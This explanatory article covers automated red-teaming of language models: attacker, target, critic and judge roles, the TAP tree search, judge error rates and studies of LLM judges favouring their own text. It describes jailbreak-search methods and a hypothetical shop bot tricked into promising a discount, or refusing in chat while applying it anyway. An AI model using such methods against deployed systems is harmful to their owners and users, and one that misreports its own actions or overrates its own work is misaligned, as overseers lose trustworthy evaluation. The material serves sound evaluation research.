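# Using one model as both attacker and critic in automated red-teaming

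## Who does what in an automated red-teaming loop

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults before someone hostile does. For a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text), it means looking for inputs that make the model do something its developer has ruled out, such as leaking private data or giving dangerous instructions. People first did this by hand, and many still do, but human testers are expensive. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives that as the reason newer approaches automate the work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) adds that automated methods reach situations human testers miss and can adapt to the weaknesses of a particular model. It traces the basic set-up to work from 2022, in which one language model writes attacks, another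 receives them, and an evaluator determines which ones worked.

Most current systems repeat that cycle many times, which adds an extra job, the critic. The **attacker** writes candidate attacks. The **target** is the model being tested, or the agent if the model can also use tools such as email or a database. The **critic** scores attempts during the search, and its scores influence which attempts the attacker builds on. The **final judge** decides which attacks succeeded for the published result. One model can do several of these jobs, and some can be done by something simpler than a language model. In the training loop of *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, the scorer that rewards the attacker may be a language model, a fixed rule or a small classifier.

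*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with four formulas, in which q is the test goal and xₖ is the attack in round k.

- τₖ = Exec(q, xₖ): the target runs on the attack and leaves a record τₖ of what it did.
- yₖ = J(q, τₖ): a judge J returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A 1 ends the loop.
- cₖ = C(τₖ): after a 0, the critic C turns the record into criticism.
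- xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, cₖ): the attacker P writes the next attempt.

Their critic writes a diagnosis in words. Many other critics return a number, which lets a search rank its attempts and pursue several at once. Each attempt the search holds in memory is a **node**, which consists of a candidate attack and, if the search has already sent it, the target's reply.

### Two rounds against a shop assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot that may describe current offers but may not promise a discount of its own. The testers want to know whether a customer can get it to promise 30% off. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing agent applications, calls that promise the attack objective, the chat window the attack surface, and each message the attacker submits a payload.

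In round one the attacker writes two customer messages, A and B. The bot answers A by restating the pricing policy and B by saying that it cannot promise anything but will pass the request to a colleague. The critic reads both exchanges and gives A a score of 2 out of 10 and B a score of 5. This search can keep only one node, so it drops A and continues with B.

In round two, the attacker gets B back, along with the bot's reply and the score, and writes two revisions. The bot answers the first by repeating the policy, and the critic gives that revision a 2. The bot answers the second by telling the customer they will get 30% off their next order. The critic gives that revision a 10, and the search stops. The final judge then checks the message and reply against the shop's written rule and records a success.

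Anyone can check the critic's score of 10 by rereading the exchange. The score of 5 is harder to check. Nobody can tell from the record whether B was really closer to the goal than A or the bot was just being polite, because the messages that A might have led to do not exist.

*GreyZone* points out that the feedback available to a red-teaming tool may reveal only part of what the agent did. If the shop's bot could also edit orders, for example, it might refuse the discount in the chat but apply it anyway. A critic that reads only the chat would then score a real failure of the bot as a failed attack.

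The **attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of test goals for which the final judge records a success. With 50 goals and 20 successes, the ASR is 40%. Wallace and colleagues use this method, counting an instance as a success if at least one attack on it works. Other papers divide by the number of attempts. If each of the 50 searches sent four messages, and each successful search produced exactly one success, the same 20 successes would give an ASR of 10%. ASRs from two papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

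### How a judge goes wrong

Red-teaming papers differ in who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 of them in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 report an attack success rate (ASR). Ready-made classifiers judged the attacks in 39 papers, language models with judging instructions in 35, a search for stock refusal phrases in 14 and human readers in 13, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm.

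The same team then gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 replies, which came from two older open models under one attack method. The paper's first author labelled all the replies by hand and found 48 successful attacks. Measured against these labels, a **false positive** is a failed attack that an evaluator records as a success, and a **false negative** is a successful attack that it records as a failure. **Precision** is the share of an evaluator's recorded successes that are real, and **recall** is the share of real successes that it records. The results for two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, are below, with precision, recall and ASR calculated from the counts.

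| | Llama Guard 3 | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes recorded | 45 | 27 |
| Real successes missed (false negatives) | 3 | 21 |
| Failures recorded as successes (false positives) | 20 | 6 |
| Failures correctly rejected | 972 | 986 |
| Precision | 45 of 65, or 69% | 27 of 33, or 82% |
| Recall | 45 of 48, or 94% | 27 of 48, or 56% |
| ASR (hand labels: 4.6%) | 6.3% | 3.2% |

Llama Guard 3 wrongly accepted 20 of 992 failed attacks, a false positive rate of about 2%. Because failed attacks outnumbered successful ones by about twenty to one, those 20 made up nearly a third of the successes it recorded. Failed attacks will far outnumber successful ones in any test of a fairly robust target, so a low false positive rate is little reassurance unless the precision is reported too.

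An accurate ASR is also weak evidence that an evaluator would make a good critic. One of the eight evaluators, GPT-4o prompted only to rate harm from 1 to 5, missed 16 successful attacks and counted 16 failed ones as successes. Its ASR therefore matched the hand-labelled 4.6%, even though a third of the attacks it counted had failed. Such errors may be tolerable when only the overall rate matters, but not in a critic, because the search acts on individual scores, and wrongly keeping one node does not make up for wrongly dropping another.

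Someone also has to choose the cutoff that turns a score into a verdict. Using the same 1-to-5 scores, Wan and colleagues counted only the 5s as successes, as some papers do, instead of everything from 3 up. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and 918 of those were rejections. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that one annotator had labeled as successes using one written criterion. The paper treats these labels as a reference point, not as ground truth.

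### Which roles share a model

Every evaluator makes errors, so it matters whether two roles in the loop make the same ones. This is most likely with a **shared model**, one model that fills two or more roles. "The model judged its own attacks" can describe several arrangements, which shift the result in different directions.

When the attacker is also the critic, the model that wrote A and B in the shop example also chooses between them. If it has a **self-preference**, a tendency to score its own text higher than the quality warrants, the search may keep weak messages that match its preferences. A separate and careful final judge would still reject the ones that fail, so the more likely harm is a wasted search and an ASR that is too low, which makes the target look safer than it is.

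This kind of sharing is easy to overlook because some systems have no component called a critic. Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has an auditor (the attacker), a target and a judge. In Anthropic's diagram of the tool, the judge scores transcripts after the conversation ends, while the auditor can roll a conversation back or end it. The model that writes an attack therefore also decides when it isn't working. GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker for prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an agent reads), is a mixed case. It sends drafts to the target through a tool that returns the target's behaviour along with feedback from judge models, but GPT-Red itself chooses which draft to revise and when to submit.

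Using the same model as critic and final judge has the opposite effect. The search keeps nodes that the critic scores highly, including some scored highly by mistake. If the same model then produces the reported result, it is likely to repeat those mistakes, which raises the ASR even though the target hasn't failed more often. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues used GPT-4 both to score nodes in TAP, a 2024 tree-search method, and to compute the main success figure, though they also checked results by hand. A **held-out judge**, a final judge whose scores the search never used, removes this particular source of error.

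The remaining option is to use the target as its own critic. It is hard to guess which way this critic would err. A bot that promised the discount because nothing in its training marked the promise as wrong may, as critic, fail to flag it. But the target may also have information about its own behaviour that an outsider has to infer. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker with either a standard Qwen3-8B (a small open model from Alibaba) or the target itself as critic, and found the target generally more effective. This supports self-criticism less than it seems to, because one of their three targets was Qwen3-8B, for which the two critics are the same model. The advantage has to come from the other two targets, Gemma-3-12b and Mixtral-8x22B, which are both larger than Qwen3-8B and may just be better judges.

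### Weights, family or conversation

The attacker and the critic can share a model to different degrees. A model's **weights** are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. When both roles run on the same weights in separate conversations, neither has access to the other's instructions or reasoning unless the surrounding program passes them along, but both have the same gaps in knowledge and the same tendencies to refuse. Training can make the two less alike. The attacker that Padmakumar and colleagues trained began as Qwen3-8B, with the same weights as their standard critic, and its weights moved further from the critic's with every update.

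Models in the same **family** have different weights but come from the same developer and usually share some training data and methods. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation gives an example run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, GPT-5-mini as target and Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, so the attacker and the final judge belong to the same family. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses three judges, one each from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, and counts an attack only if at least two of them agree.

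The closest tie is a shared **live conversation**, in which the critic continues the session where the earlier events took place, with the instructions, tool results and any visible reasoning still in its context. Kang and colleagues use the same underlying model in every role within a comparison and vary only which session does which job, so their design can separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the weights.

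The table gives one system for each arrangement. One of these, *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), is a benchmark of attacks on office software agents and uses a single model for nearly every job.

| Roles held together | Source | Who does what | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and critic | Meridian Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes messages and chooses when to roll back; Claude Opus 4.6 judges afterwards | Live conversation; the final judge is from the same family |
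| Critic and final judge | Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 scores nodes and reported success; Vicuna-13B attacks | Weights |
| Target and critic | Kang and colleagues | The target's session diagnoses the failed attack; a separate session writes the next; a check of the simulated environment decides success | Live conversation; the attacker has the same weights |
| Attacker, critic and final judge | Dingeto and Leeney | Claude Haiku 4.5 attacks, gives feedback and judges | Weights |
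| All four roles | Dingeto and Leeney | The same, in the runs where Haiku 4.5 is also the target | Weights |
| Final judge apart from the rest | Padmakumar and colleagues, tests on new goals | A trained Qwen3-8B attacks; pattern-matching programs judge | Nothing |

Builders mostly have practical reasons for using one model as both attacker and critic. They deal with one supplier and one bill, and have fewer components to check when something breaks. Some also lack an alternative. Padmakumar and colleagues wanted attacks on goals that existing safety classifiers cover badly, so they had to use a general-purpose model for scoring during training. A single interface makes it equally easy to reuse one model or use separate ones. In Petri, the user names the model for each role with one option on the same command.

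A shared model raises the risk of biased results but does not show that they are biased. When Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 re-judge a sample of attempts in which Haiku 4.5 had filled every role, the two judges mostly agreed. Where they differed, GPT-5.4 more often found harm where Haiku had not, which is the reverse of what self-preference would produce. However, this check was a **re-scoring** of stored results. It did not repeat the search, so it could not show which attacks the attacker would have written with a different critic.

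## How the critic's scores steer the search

A critic's score can determine which attempts are kept, end the search, and serve as feedback for the attacker's next draft. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024, uses the score in all three ways. The models in those experiments are out of date, but the method is still in use. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* lists it among the techniques found in open-source testing toolkits such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak.

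### One round of TAP

TAP builds a separate tree for each test goal. Each node holds one candidate attack and the conversation that led to it. Three numbers limit the tree's growth: how many new versions the attacker writes from each node (4 in the main experiments), how many nodes survive a round (10), and how many rounds the search may run (10). A round goes like this:

1. **Branching.** The attacker reads the conversation stored in each surviving node and writes four new candidates from it.
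2. **Topic check.** Before the target sees anything, the critic compares each candidate with the test goal and answers yes or no: does it still ask for the same thing? A "no" deletes the node.
3. **Reply score.** The target answers the remaining candidates, and the critic scores each answer from 1 to 10.
4. **Stopping.** A score of 10 counts as a success. TAP returns that candidate and ends the search for that goal.
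5. **Pruning.** If nothing scored 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring nodes, chooses arbitrarily between ties, and deletes the rest. Each survivor's conversation now includes the latest candidate, reply and score, so the attacker sees them in the next round.

The topic check scores the attacker's message, since the target hasn't written anything yet, and the reply score rates the target's text. If one model is both attacker and critic, it grades its own writing in the topic check, so self-preference can bias that score directly. Self-preference can also affect the reply score less directly, because TAP's critic sees the attacker's message next to the reply.

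TAP used different models as attacker and critic. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote the candidates, and GPT-4 did both the topic check and the scoring. Both models were also among the paper's nine targets, so GPT-4 was target, critic and final judge in one set of runs, and Vicuna-13B was both attacker and target in another.

With these settings, a search that never succeeds can send the target up to 340 messages: 4 in round one, 16 in round two and 40 in each of the other eight. The paper reports an average of only 66 for Llama-2-7B, even though 48 of the 50 searches against it failed and nearly all of them should have come close to 340. The topic check is the only step that removes a candidate before the target sees it, so it must have cut away most of those trees.

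Pruning by score played a much smaller role, at least on easier targets. It removes candidates only when more than ten in a round pass the topic check. Searches against GPT-4 Turbo averaged 22.5 messages, enough for at most about two such rounds.

### Taking TAP apart

Mehrotra and colleagues removed or replaced parts of TAP and repeated the search with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Every row below uses the same 50 goals, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the final judge.

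| Version of TAP | ASR | Average messages to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, GPT-4 as critic | 84% | 22.5 |
| No topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching (one new candidate per node) | 48% | 33.1 |
| GPT-4 as critic, but with yes/no reply scores | 86% | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as critic | 4% | 4.4 |
| Search for refusal phrases as critic, no topic check | 4% | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard as critic, no topic check | 26% | 78.7 |

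The paper calls the version without a topic check "No-Prune", which is misleading because it still deletes all but the ten highest-scoring nodes each round. The paper suggests this version did worse because off-topic candidates can fill the ten places and push out the useful ones. The drop from 84% to 72% is only six goals, and the paper gives no error bars, so it could be chance. The rise from 22.5 to 55.4 messages is harder to attribute to chance. The topic check clearly saves messages, but it may not help the search find more failures.

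None of these versions removes ranking, but the one with yes/no scores nearly does. A "yes" ends the search, so every remaining node has the score "no" and the choice of the ten best is arbitrary. The ASR was 86%, against 84% with the full scale, so ranking unfinished attempts by score made no measurable difference on this target. This counts against the idea that fine-grained scores guide the search, though it fits the message counts. Ranking may well matter more against targets that take longer to break, but the paper does not include this comparison for such a target.

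Replacing the critic had by far the largest effect. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the nodes, the attack succeeded on 2 goals instead of 42, although the attacker, the target and the final judge were unchanged. According to the paper, this critic wrongly declared success and stopped the search, usually within the first few messages. Someone who saw only the 4% success rate would conclude that GPT-4 Turbo was nearly immune to the attack.

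Llama Guard's 26% is harder to interpret because this critic both judged replies without seeing the goal and did no topic check. GPT-4 without a topic check reached 72%, and yes/no scores don't seem to lower the success rate, so most of the remaining 46-point gap probably comes from Llama Guard's verdicts.

GPT-4 made mistakes as a critic too. Mehrotra and colleagues report a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of zero. The zero seems inconsistent with their own hand labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a target, which gave a higher attack success rate (80%) than GPT-4's labels did (76%). On most other targets the hand-labelled rate was lower than the critic's, for example 76% instead of 84% for GPT-4 Turbo and 70% instead of 98% for Google's PaLM 2. Every false success also ended a search while the attacker still had messages to send and might have found a real success.

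### Where later searches get their scores

Three papers from 2025 also search a tree of candidate attacks, but they get the value of a node from different places.

RedHit and Better Red Teaming both use **Monte Carlo tree search**, which handles low scores more gently than TAP does. It doesn't delete weak nodes after each round. It passes each new score up to all the node's ancestors, then decides where to look next by balancing good results against neglect. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, give the rule as

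value = W/N + C·√(2 ln Nₚ / N)

where W is the total reward a node has collected, N is the number of visits to it, Nₚ is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets how much neglect counts. The first term is the node's average reward. The second grows when the search keeps visiting the node's siblings instead, so an underrated branch can get another chance if the budget lasts. The cost is that errors spread. If a critic overrates one node by 4 points, and that node accounts for one of its parent's four visits, the parent's average rises by a full point.

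*RedHit* (Sorkhpour, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) sends each candidate to the target six times and sets the node's value to the fraction of replies in which Garak's automatic detectors find a successful prompt injection. Repetition averages out random variation in the target's replies, but it doesn't help with a detector that misreads a certain kind of reply, because it will probably misread all six. The same detectors supply the scores for fine-tuning the attacker and for the reported ASR. Removing the tree search lowered the ASR against Llama 3 from 85% to 74%. Since Garak scored both versions, some of the tree search's 11-point gain could reflect a better fit to the detectors rather than more failures by the target.

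Better Red Teaming uses a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which it calls a world model, to write the candidates and predict what will follow from them. A judge model then scores the outcome, but the paper doesn't state plainly whether that outcome is the target's real reply or the world model's prediction of one. If it is a prediction, the attacker supplies the evidence for its own score, and a candidate scores well whenever the attacker predicts that the target will fail. That would be close to using the attacker as its own critic, even though a separate model gives the score.

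The node values in Better Red Teaming also include a bonus for coherent text and a penalty for each extra step, neither of which measures whether the target failed. Removing the whole reward system cut the ASR against Vicuna-7B from 90% to 10%, and removing the tree search cut it to zero. These drops are weaker evidence that scores matter than they appear, because Chen and colleagues also report that sending the test goals as plain requests succeeded 20% of the time on the same model. The search without rewards did worse than that, which suggests that removing them broke something besides the guidance.

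*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) describes DialTree, which trains an attacker on a tree of conversations without ranking unfinished attempts. A safety classifier marks each exchange as a success or not, and the attacker gets a reward of 1 if any exchange in the conversation succeeded and 0 otherwise. Separate filters delete malformed and off-topic branches, and if too many remain, the program keeps a random selection. Bias can't distort intermediate scores because there are none, but an exchange wrongly marked as a success still ends its branch and earns the attacker a reward.

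Guo and colleagues measured the reported ASR with the tree search off and GPT-4o as a held-out judge, so their ablation shows how the filters affected what the attacker learned. Training without the topic filter lowered the ASR by 3.5 to 10 points on three targets, and training without either filter lowered it by 17 to 33.5 points. As in TAP, a simple check on the attacker's own text seems useful.

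In a newer test, TAP succeeded against GPT-4o on 20% of goals, while the original paper reported 94%. The newer test used a different set of 200 goals and counted only the judge's highest score as a success, so the gap is weak evidence that the target or the method had changed.

| Search | What sets a node's value | Whose text it scores | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4, from 1 to 10 | The target's, after a topic check on the attacker's | GPT-4 |
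| RedHit, by Sorkhpour and colleagues | Share of six replies flagged by detectors | The target's | The same detectors |
| Better Red Teaming, by Chen and colleagues | A judge model, plus bonuses and penalties | The target's, or a prediction of it | HarmBench classifier |
| DialTree, by Guo and colleagues | A safety classifier, success or failure | The target's, read with the attacker's message | GPT-4o |

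### What a wrong score does

Suppose a search has four candidates and stops when one scores 8. The "true score" in the table is the one a perfectly accurate critic would give.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Critic adds 2 to everything | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Critic adds 0, 1, 4 and 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

In the second row the order is still right, but the search stops with a false success because candidate 1 has reached 8. If it continued, it would keep the same candidates as it would with an accurate critic. If the testers knew about the bonus, they could fix this by raising the cutoff to 10.

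This matters for shared models because one attacker usually writes all the candidates in a search. If the critic likes that attacker's text and adds the same bonus to all of it, the bonus cancels out in any comparison between candidates. A model can therefore have a large self-preference on average, which is something researchers can measure, and still rank its own attempts correctly. Ranking suffers only when the bonus varies from one candidate to the next. (The exception is the top of the scale. On a scale that ends at 10, a bonus of 2 turns true scores of 8, 9 and 10 into the same score.)

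In the third row, the bonus does vary, and candidate 3 leads although it is only third best. A search that keeps one node drops the best candidate. A search that keeps two takes candidate 3 and one of candidates 1 and 2, which are tied, so it loses the best candidate half the time. A search that keeps three loses nothing important. Keeping more nodes protects against this kind of error but requires more messages.

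The damage can grow in later rounds. Suppose each revision raises the true score by 1. Candidate 1 would have reached 8 in two rounds, whereas candidate 3 needs five and probably won't get them. If the critic keeps adding 4 to the scores of candidate 3's descendants, the next revision will have a true score of 4 but a recorded score of 8, and the search will stop. A careful final judge will then reject the result, and the goal will be recorded as one the target resisted.

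### Why the winning score is too high

Even an unbiased critic tends to overrate the candidate the search picks. If four candidates all deserve a 5, and the critic scores each one a point too high or a point too low, equally often, the highest score will be a 6 unless all four are too low. That happens one time in 16, so the winning score averages 5.875.

The same thing happens when the candidates differ in quality. Write each recorded score as sᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ, where tᵢ is the true score and eᵢ is an error that averages zero. Then

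average of the highest sᵢ ≥ highest tᵢ ≥ average true score of the winner.

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest recorded score is at least as high as the best candidate's score, which is right on average. The right-hand inequality holds because no winner can be better than the best candidate. The left-hand gap is exaggeration, and the right-hand gap is the quality lost by sometimes picking the wrong candidate.

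The top score tends to overstate a candidate's quality more when the critic scores more candidates. If the candidates are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the top score is too high by about 1.0 point on average with four candidates, 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with forty. TAP can score forty in a single round. If all forty deserve a 5, the top score will average about 7.2, so the search will appear to be making progress. The effect is smaller when one candidate is far better than the rest, because that candidate will usually score highest despite the critic's errors.

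Scoring the winner a second time removes the part of the error that was due to chance. In the example with four candidates, the new score would average 5. Rescoring doesn't remove a bias towards a particular text, because a critic that overrated the text once is likely to do so again. These four papers report success rates, not repeated scores of the same nodes, so we can't tell from them how large either effect is in a real search.

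### What pruning hides

Pruning mistakes are much harder to detect than false successes because the log can't contain the attacks that would have developed from a deleted node, like message A in the shop example. If the topic check deletes a node, there is also no reply to reread, because the target never saw the message. Monte Carlo tree search can have a similar problem. If it keeps putting off a branch until the budget runs out, the effect is the same as deleting it.

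The published results then contain a failed search for that goal, just as they would if the target had been safe. A better final judge can't correct this, because it scores only the attacks the search found. The TAP run with GPT-3.5 Turbo as critic shows the problem, even though the critic's mistake there was stopping too soon. The 4% figure from GPT-4, the held-out judge in that run, may have accurately described the attacks it was given, but it was a very poor estimate of how often GPT-4 Turbo could be made to fail. Only a second run of the search, with another critic, made that clear.

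## Whether a model overrates its own text

In TAP's topic check, a model that is both attacker and critic grades its own messages, so its self-preference can affect the search. Researchers have measured self-preference many times, but nearly always on ordinary text such as answers, summaries and programs. Their estimates range from zero to very large, and much of the variation comes from how they measure it.

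The simplest method is to have a model compare its own answers with another model's and count how often it prefers its own. A high count doesn't prove that the model overrates itself, because its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judge the same pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen preferred its own answer 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answer 50.0% of the time. A panel of three outside models preferred Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers, although the comparison with Llama alone would suggest mild self-preference.

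### Subtracting an outside verdict

Chen and Wang's team turned this comparison into the **DBG score**, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the gold judges prefer that answer.

The gold judges are the three outside models, whose combined votes stand in for true quality. Qwen's score in the example is 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 points.

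The DBG score is based on the assumption that a judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better that answer really is, b is the judge's bias (zero for an unbiased judge), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The same bias therefore changes more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. With b = 1, the probability that the judge prefers its own answer rises from 50% to 73% if the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 98% if its own answer is already better by δ = 3. A DBG score near zero can mean that the judge is fair, or that the answers were too unequal for its bias to have much effect.

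The gold judges are also only a stand-in for human judgment. On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, human annotators preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the gold judges 66%, but the annotators and judges gave the same verdict on only 74 of the 100. That is tolerable for an average, but a DBG score of two or three points is not convincing evidence that a model overrates its own text.

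When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are fairer judges, but the smallest model's score could also come from choosing at random. A random judge prefers its own answer half the time, so if the gold judges prefer that answer only 8% of the time, the random judge gets a DBG score of 42 without any self-preference.

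### Comparing with someone else's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for exactly this problem. They took the questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer, and recorded how strongly the judge voted for its own answer anyway. Then they swapped in an answer from another model that had also lost to the reference, and asked the judge again. Self-preference is whatever the judge gives its own bad answer beyond what it gives the other model's:

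self-preference = average of [s(own bad answer) − s(other model's bad answer)],

where s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the reference.

Suppose a model and a rival answer 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right on 80. As judge, it splits its vote like this:

| | Own answer right (80 questions) | Own answer wrong (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
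| Average vote for its own answer | 90% | 50% |
| Average vote for a third model's wrong answer | not needed | 42% |

Overall, the model votes for its own answer 82% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%) and for the rival's 18%. Nearly all of this 64-point gap is deserved, because the model's answer is right on 80% of the questions. The DBG score is only 2 points (82 − 80) because the 10 points of credit the model gives its wrong answers are mostly offset by the 8 points it withholds from its right ones. On the 20 questions it got wrong, the model votes for its own answer 50% of the time, but it also votes for wrong answers it didn't write 42% of the time. Only the 8-point difference can count as self-preference. The other 42 points come from the model's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones on questions it couldn't solve.

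Roytburg's team applied the control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, poor judgement accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods reported, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. (The abstract words the 89.6% differently, but the introduction and conclusion both support this reading.) The result reversed in one experiment, on news summaries. GPT-4 had seemed to favour its own inferior summaries, but with the control it favoured other models' inferior summaries more, by 18 and 23 points on the two datasets.

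The remaining tenth is an average, and some judges retain far more of their self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven judges still showed significant self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. On maths problems, the average reduction was 99%, but seven of the eleven judges had self-preference scores below zero, which offset the scores of others that stayed well above zero.

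The control also reverses the finding about size. Roytburg's team reused the answers and gold judgments that Chen and Wang's team had released for AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The half-billion-parameter Qwen voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. After the control, its self-preference was −0.2 points, compared with 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. In this family, the small judges were mostly incompetent, while the larger ones were more competent but favored their own answers more.

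The control may remove too much. If the other bad answer comes from a model closely related to the judge, the control cancels out any preference for the style the two models share, along with the effect of poor judgement.

### Errors that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the need for gold judges in part of their study by choosing tasks that a program can mark. Their judges worked from a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, and decided, for example, whether a piece of code would pass a particular test. Running the code gave the true answer. For each judge they computed

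ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes.

A lenient judge passes every model's failures more often, which raises the numerator and denominator alike, so the ratio stays near 1 unless the judge is especially lenient towards itself. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family.

On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the twelve judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and few were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, most were above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it seems because its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall. A judge would have the same ratio if it wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own.

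Pombal and colleagues tested whether the apparent bias could arise because a strong programmer's remaining mistakes are subtle enough to fool any judge. They sorted the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them and recomputed the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. The ratio for the open model GPT-oss-120B fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so subtle mistakes may explain much of its apparent bias.

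Results were more mixed on HealthBench, which covers medical advice and uses criteria that are partly matters of opinion. The reference verdict was the majority vote of five models. Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and after adjusting for its general leniency, it gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than the reference did.

### Ranking the same answer twice

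Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, held the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Then each model ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. **Answer Rank Bias** is

average place that the other seven judges give an answer − place that its own author gives it.

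If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. All the models rank a good answer highly, so subtracting one rank from the other removes the effect of quality.

The average was +1.22 places, and all eight judges were above zero. The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the last column below shows the same comparison using those scores. The first two columns of numbers follow from the published biases and win rates.

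| Model | Place from the other judges | Place from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
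| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Ansari and colleagues note that the bias doesn't follow the quality of the answers, and cite Opus, which was the best of the eight but had only the fourth-largest bias. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers second on average, though, so Opus could rank them only about one place higher, and it ranked them 0.97 places higher.

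The two measures of bias give opposite results for Terra. It ranked its own answers near the top but scored them three-quarters of a point lower than the other judges did. This may be because Terra scores every model harshly, which the score comparison doesn't adjust for.

Answer Rank Bias can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for a certain kind of answer. A judge that favors long lists of sources, and writes them, will rank its own answers higher than other judges do, but it would also rank another model's answers higher if they had long lists. We also don't know whose rankings were right, because the physicians' review of the answers is unfinished. Sol's rankings may reflect merits that the other seven missed.

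Another 2026 study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, is evidence that self-preference is not universal. It used pairs of answers of equal quality and reports that 8 of 20 models favoured their own text, 9 favoured the other model's, and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own text.

### Why it might happen

One proposed cause is familiarity. A text has low **perplexity** for a language model if the model finds its words, on the whole, probable. A model's own writing almost always has low perplexity for that model, because the model chose words it found probable, so a judge that rewards predictable text would favor its own. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing judges' own outputs with others of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming but only 1.03 on medical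 advice. Familiarity therefore can't fully explain the programming result, though it could explain most of the medical one.

Length is a weaker candidate for explaining self-preference. On the physicians' questions, judges ranked an answer twice as long 1.3 places higher on average, but it is less clear whether length increases self-preference. It did in Pombal's programming and medical tests and in Ansari's simulated consultations with patients. In Ansari's tests of single answers, however, models favoured their own answers less when they had written more than usual.

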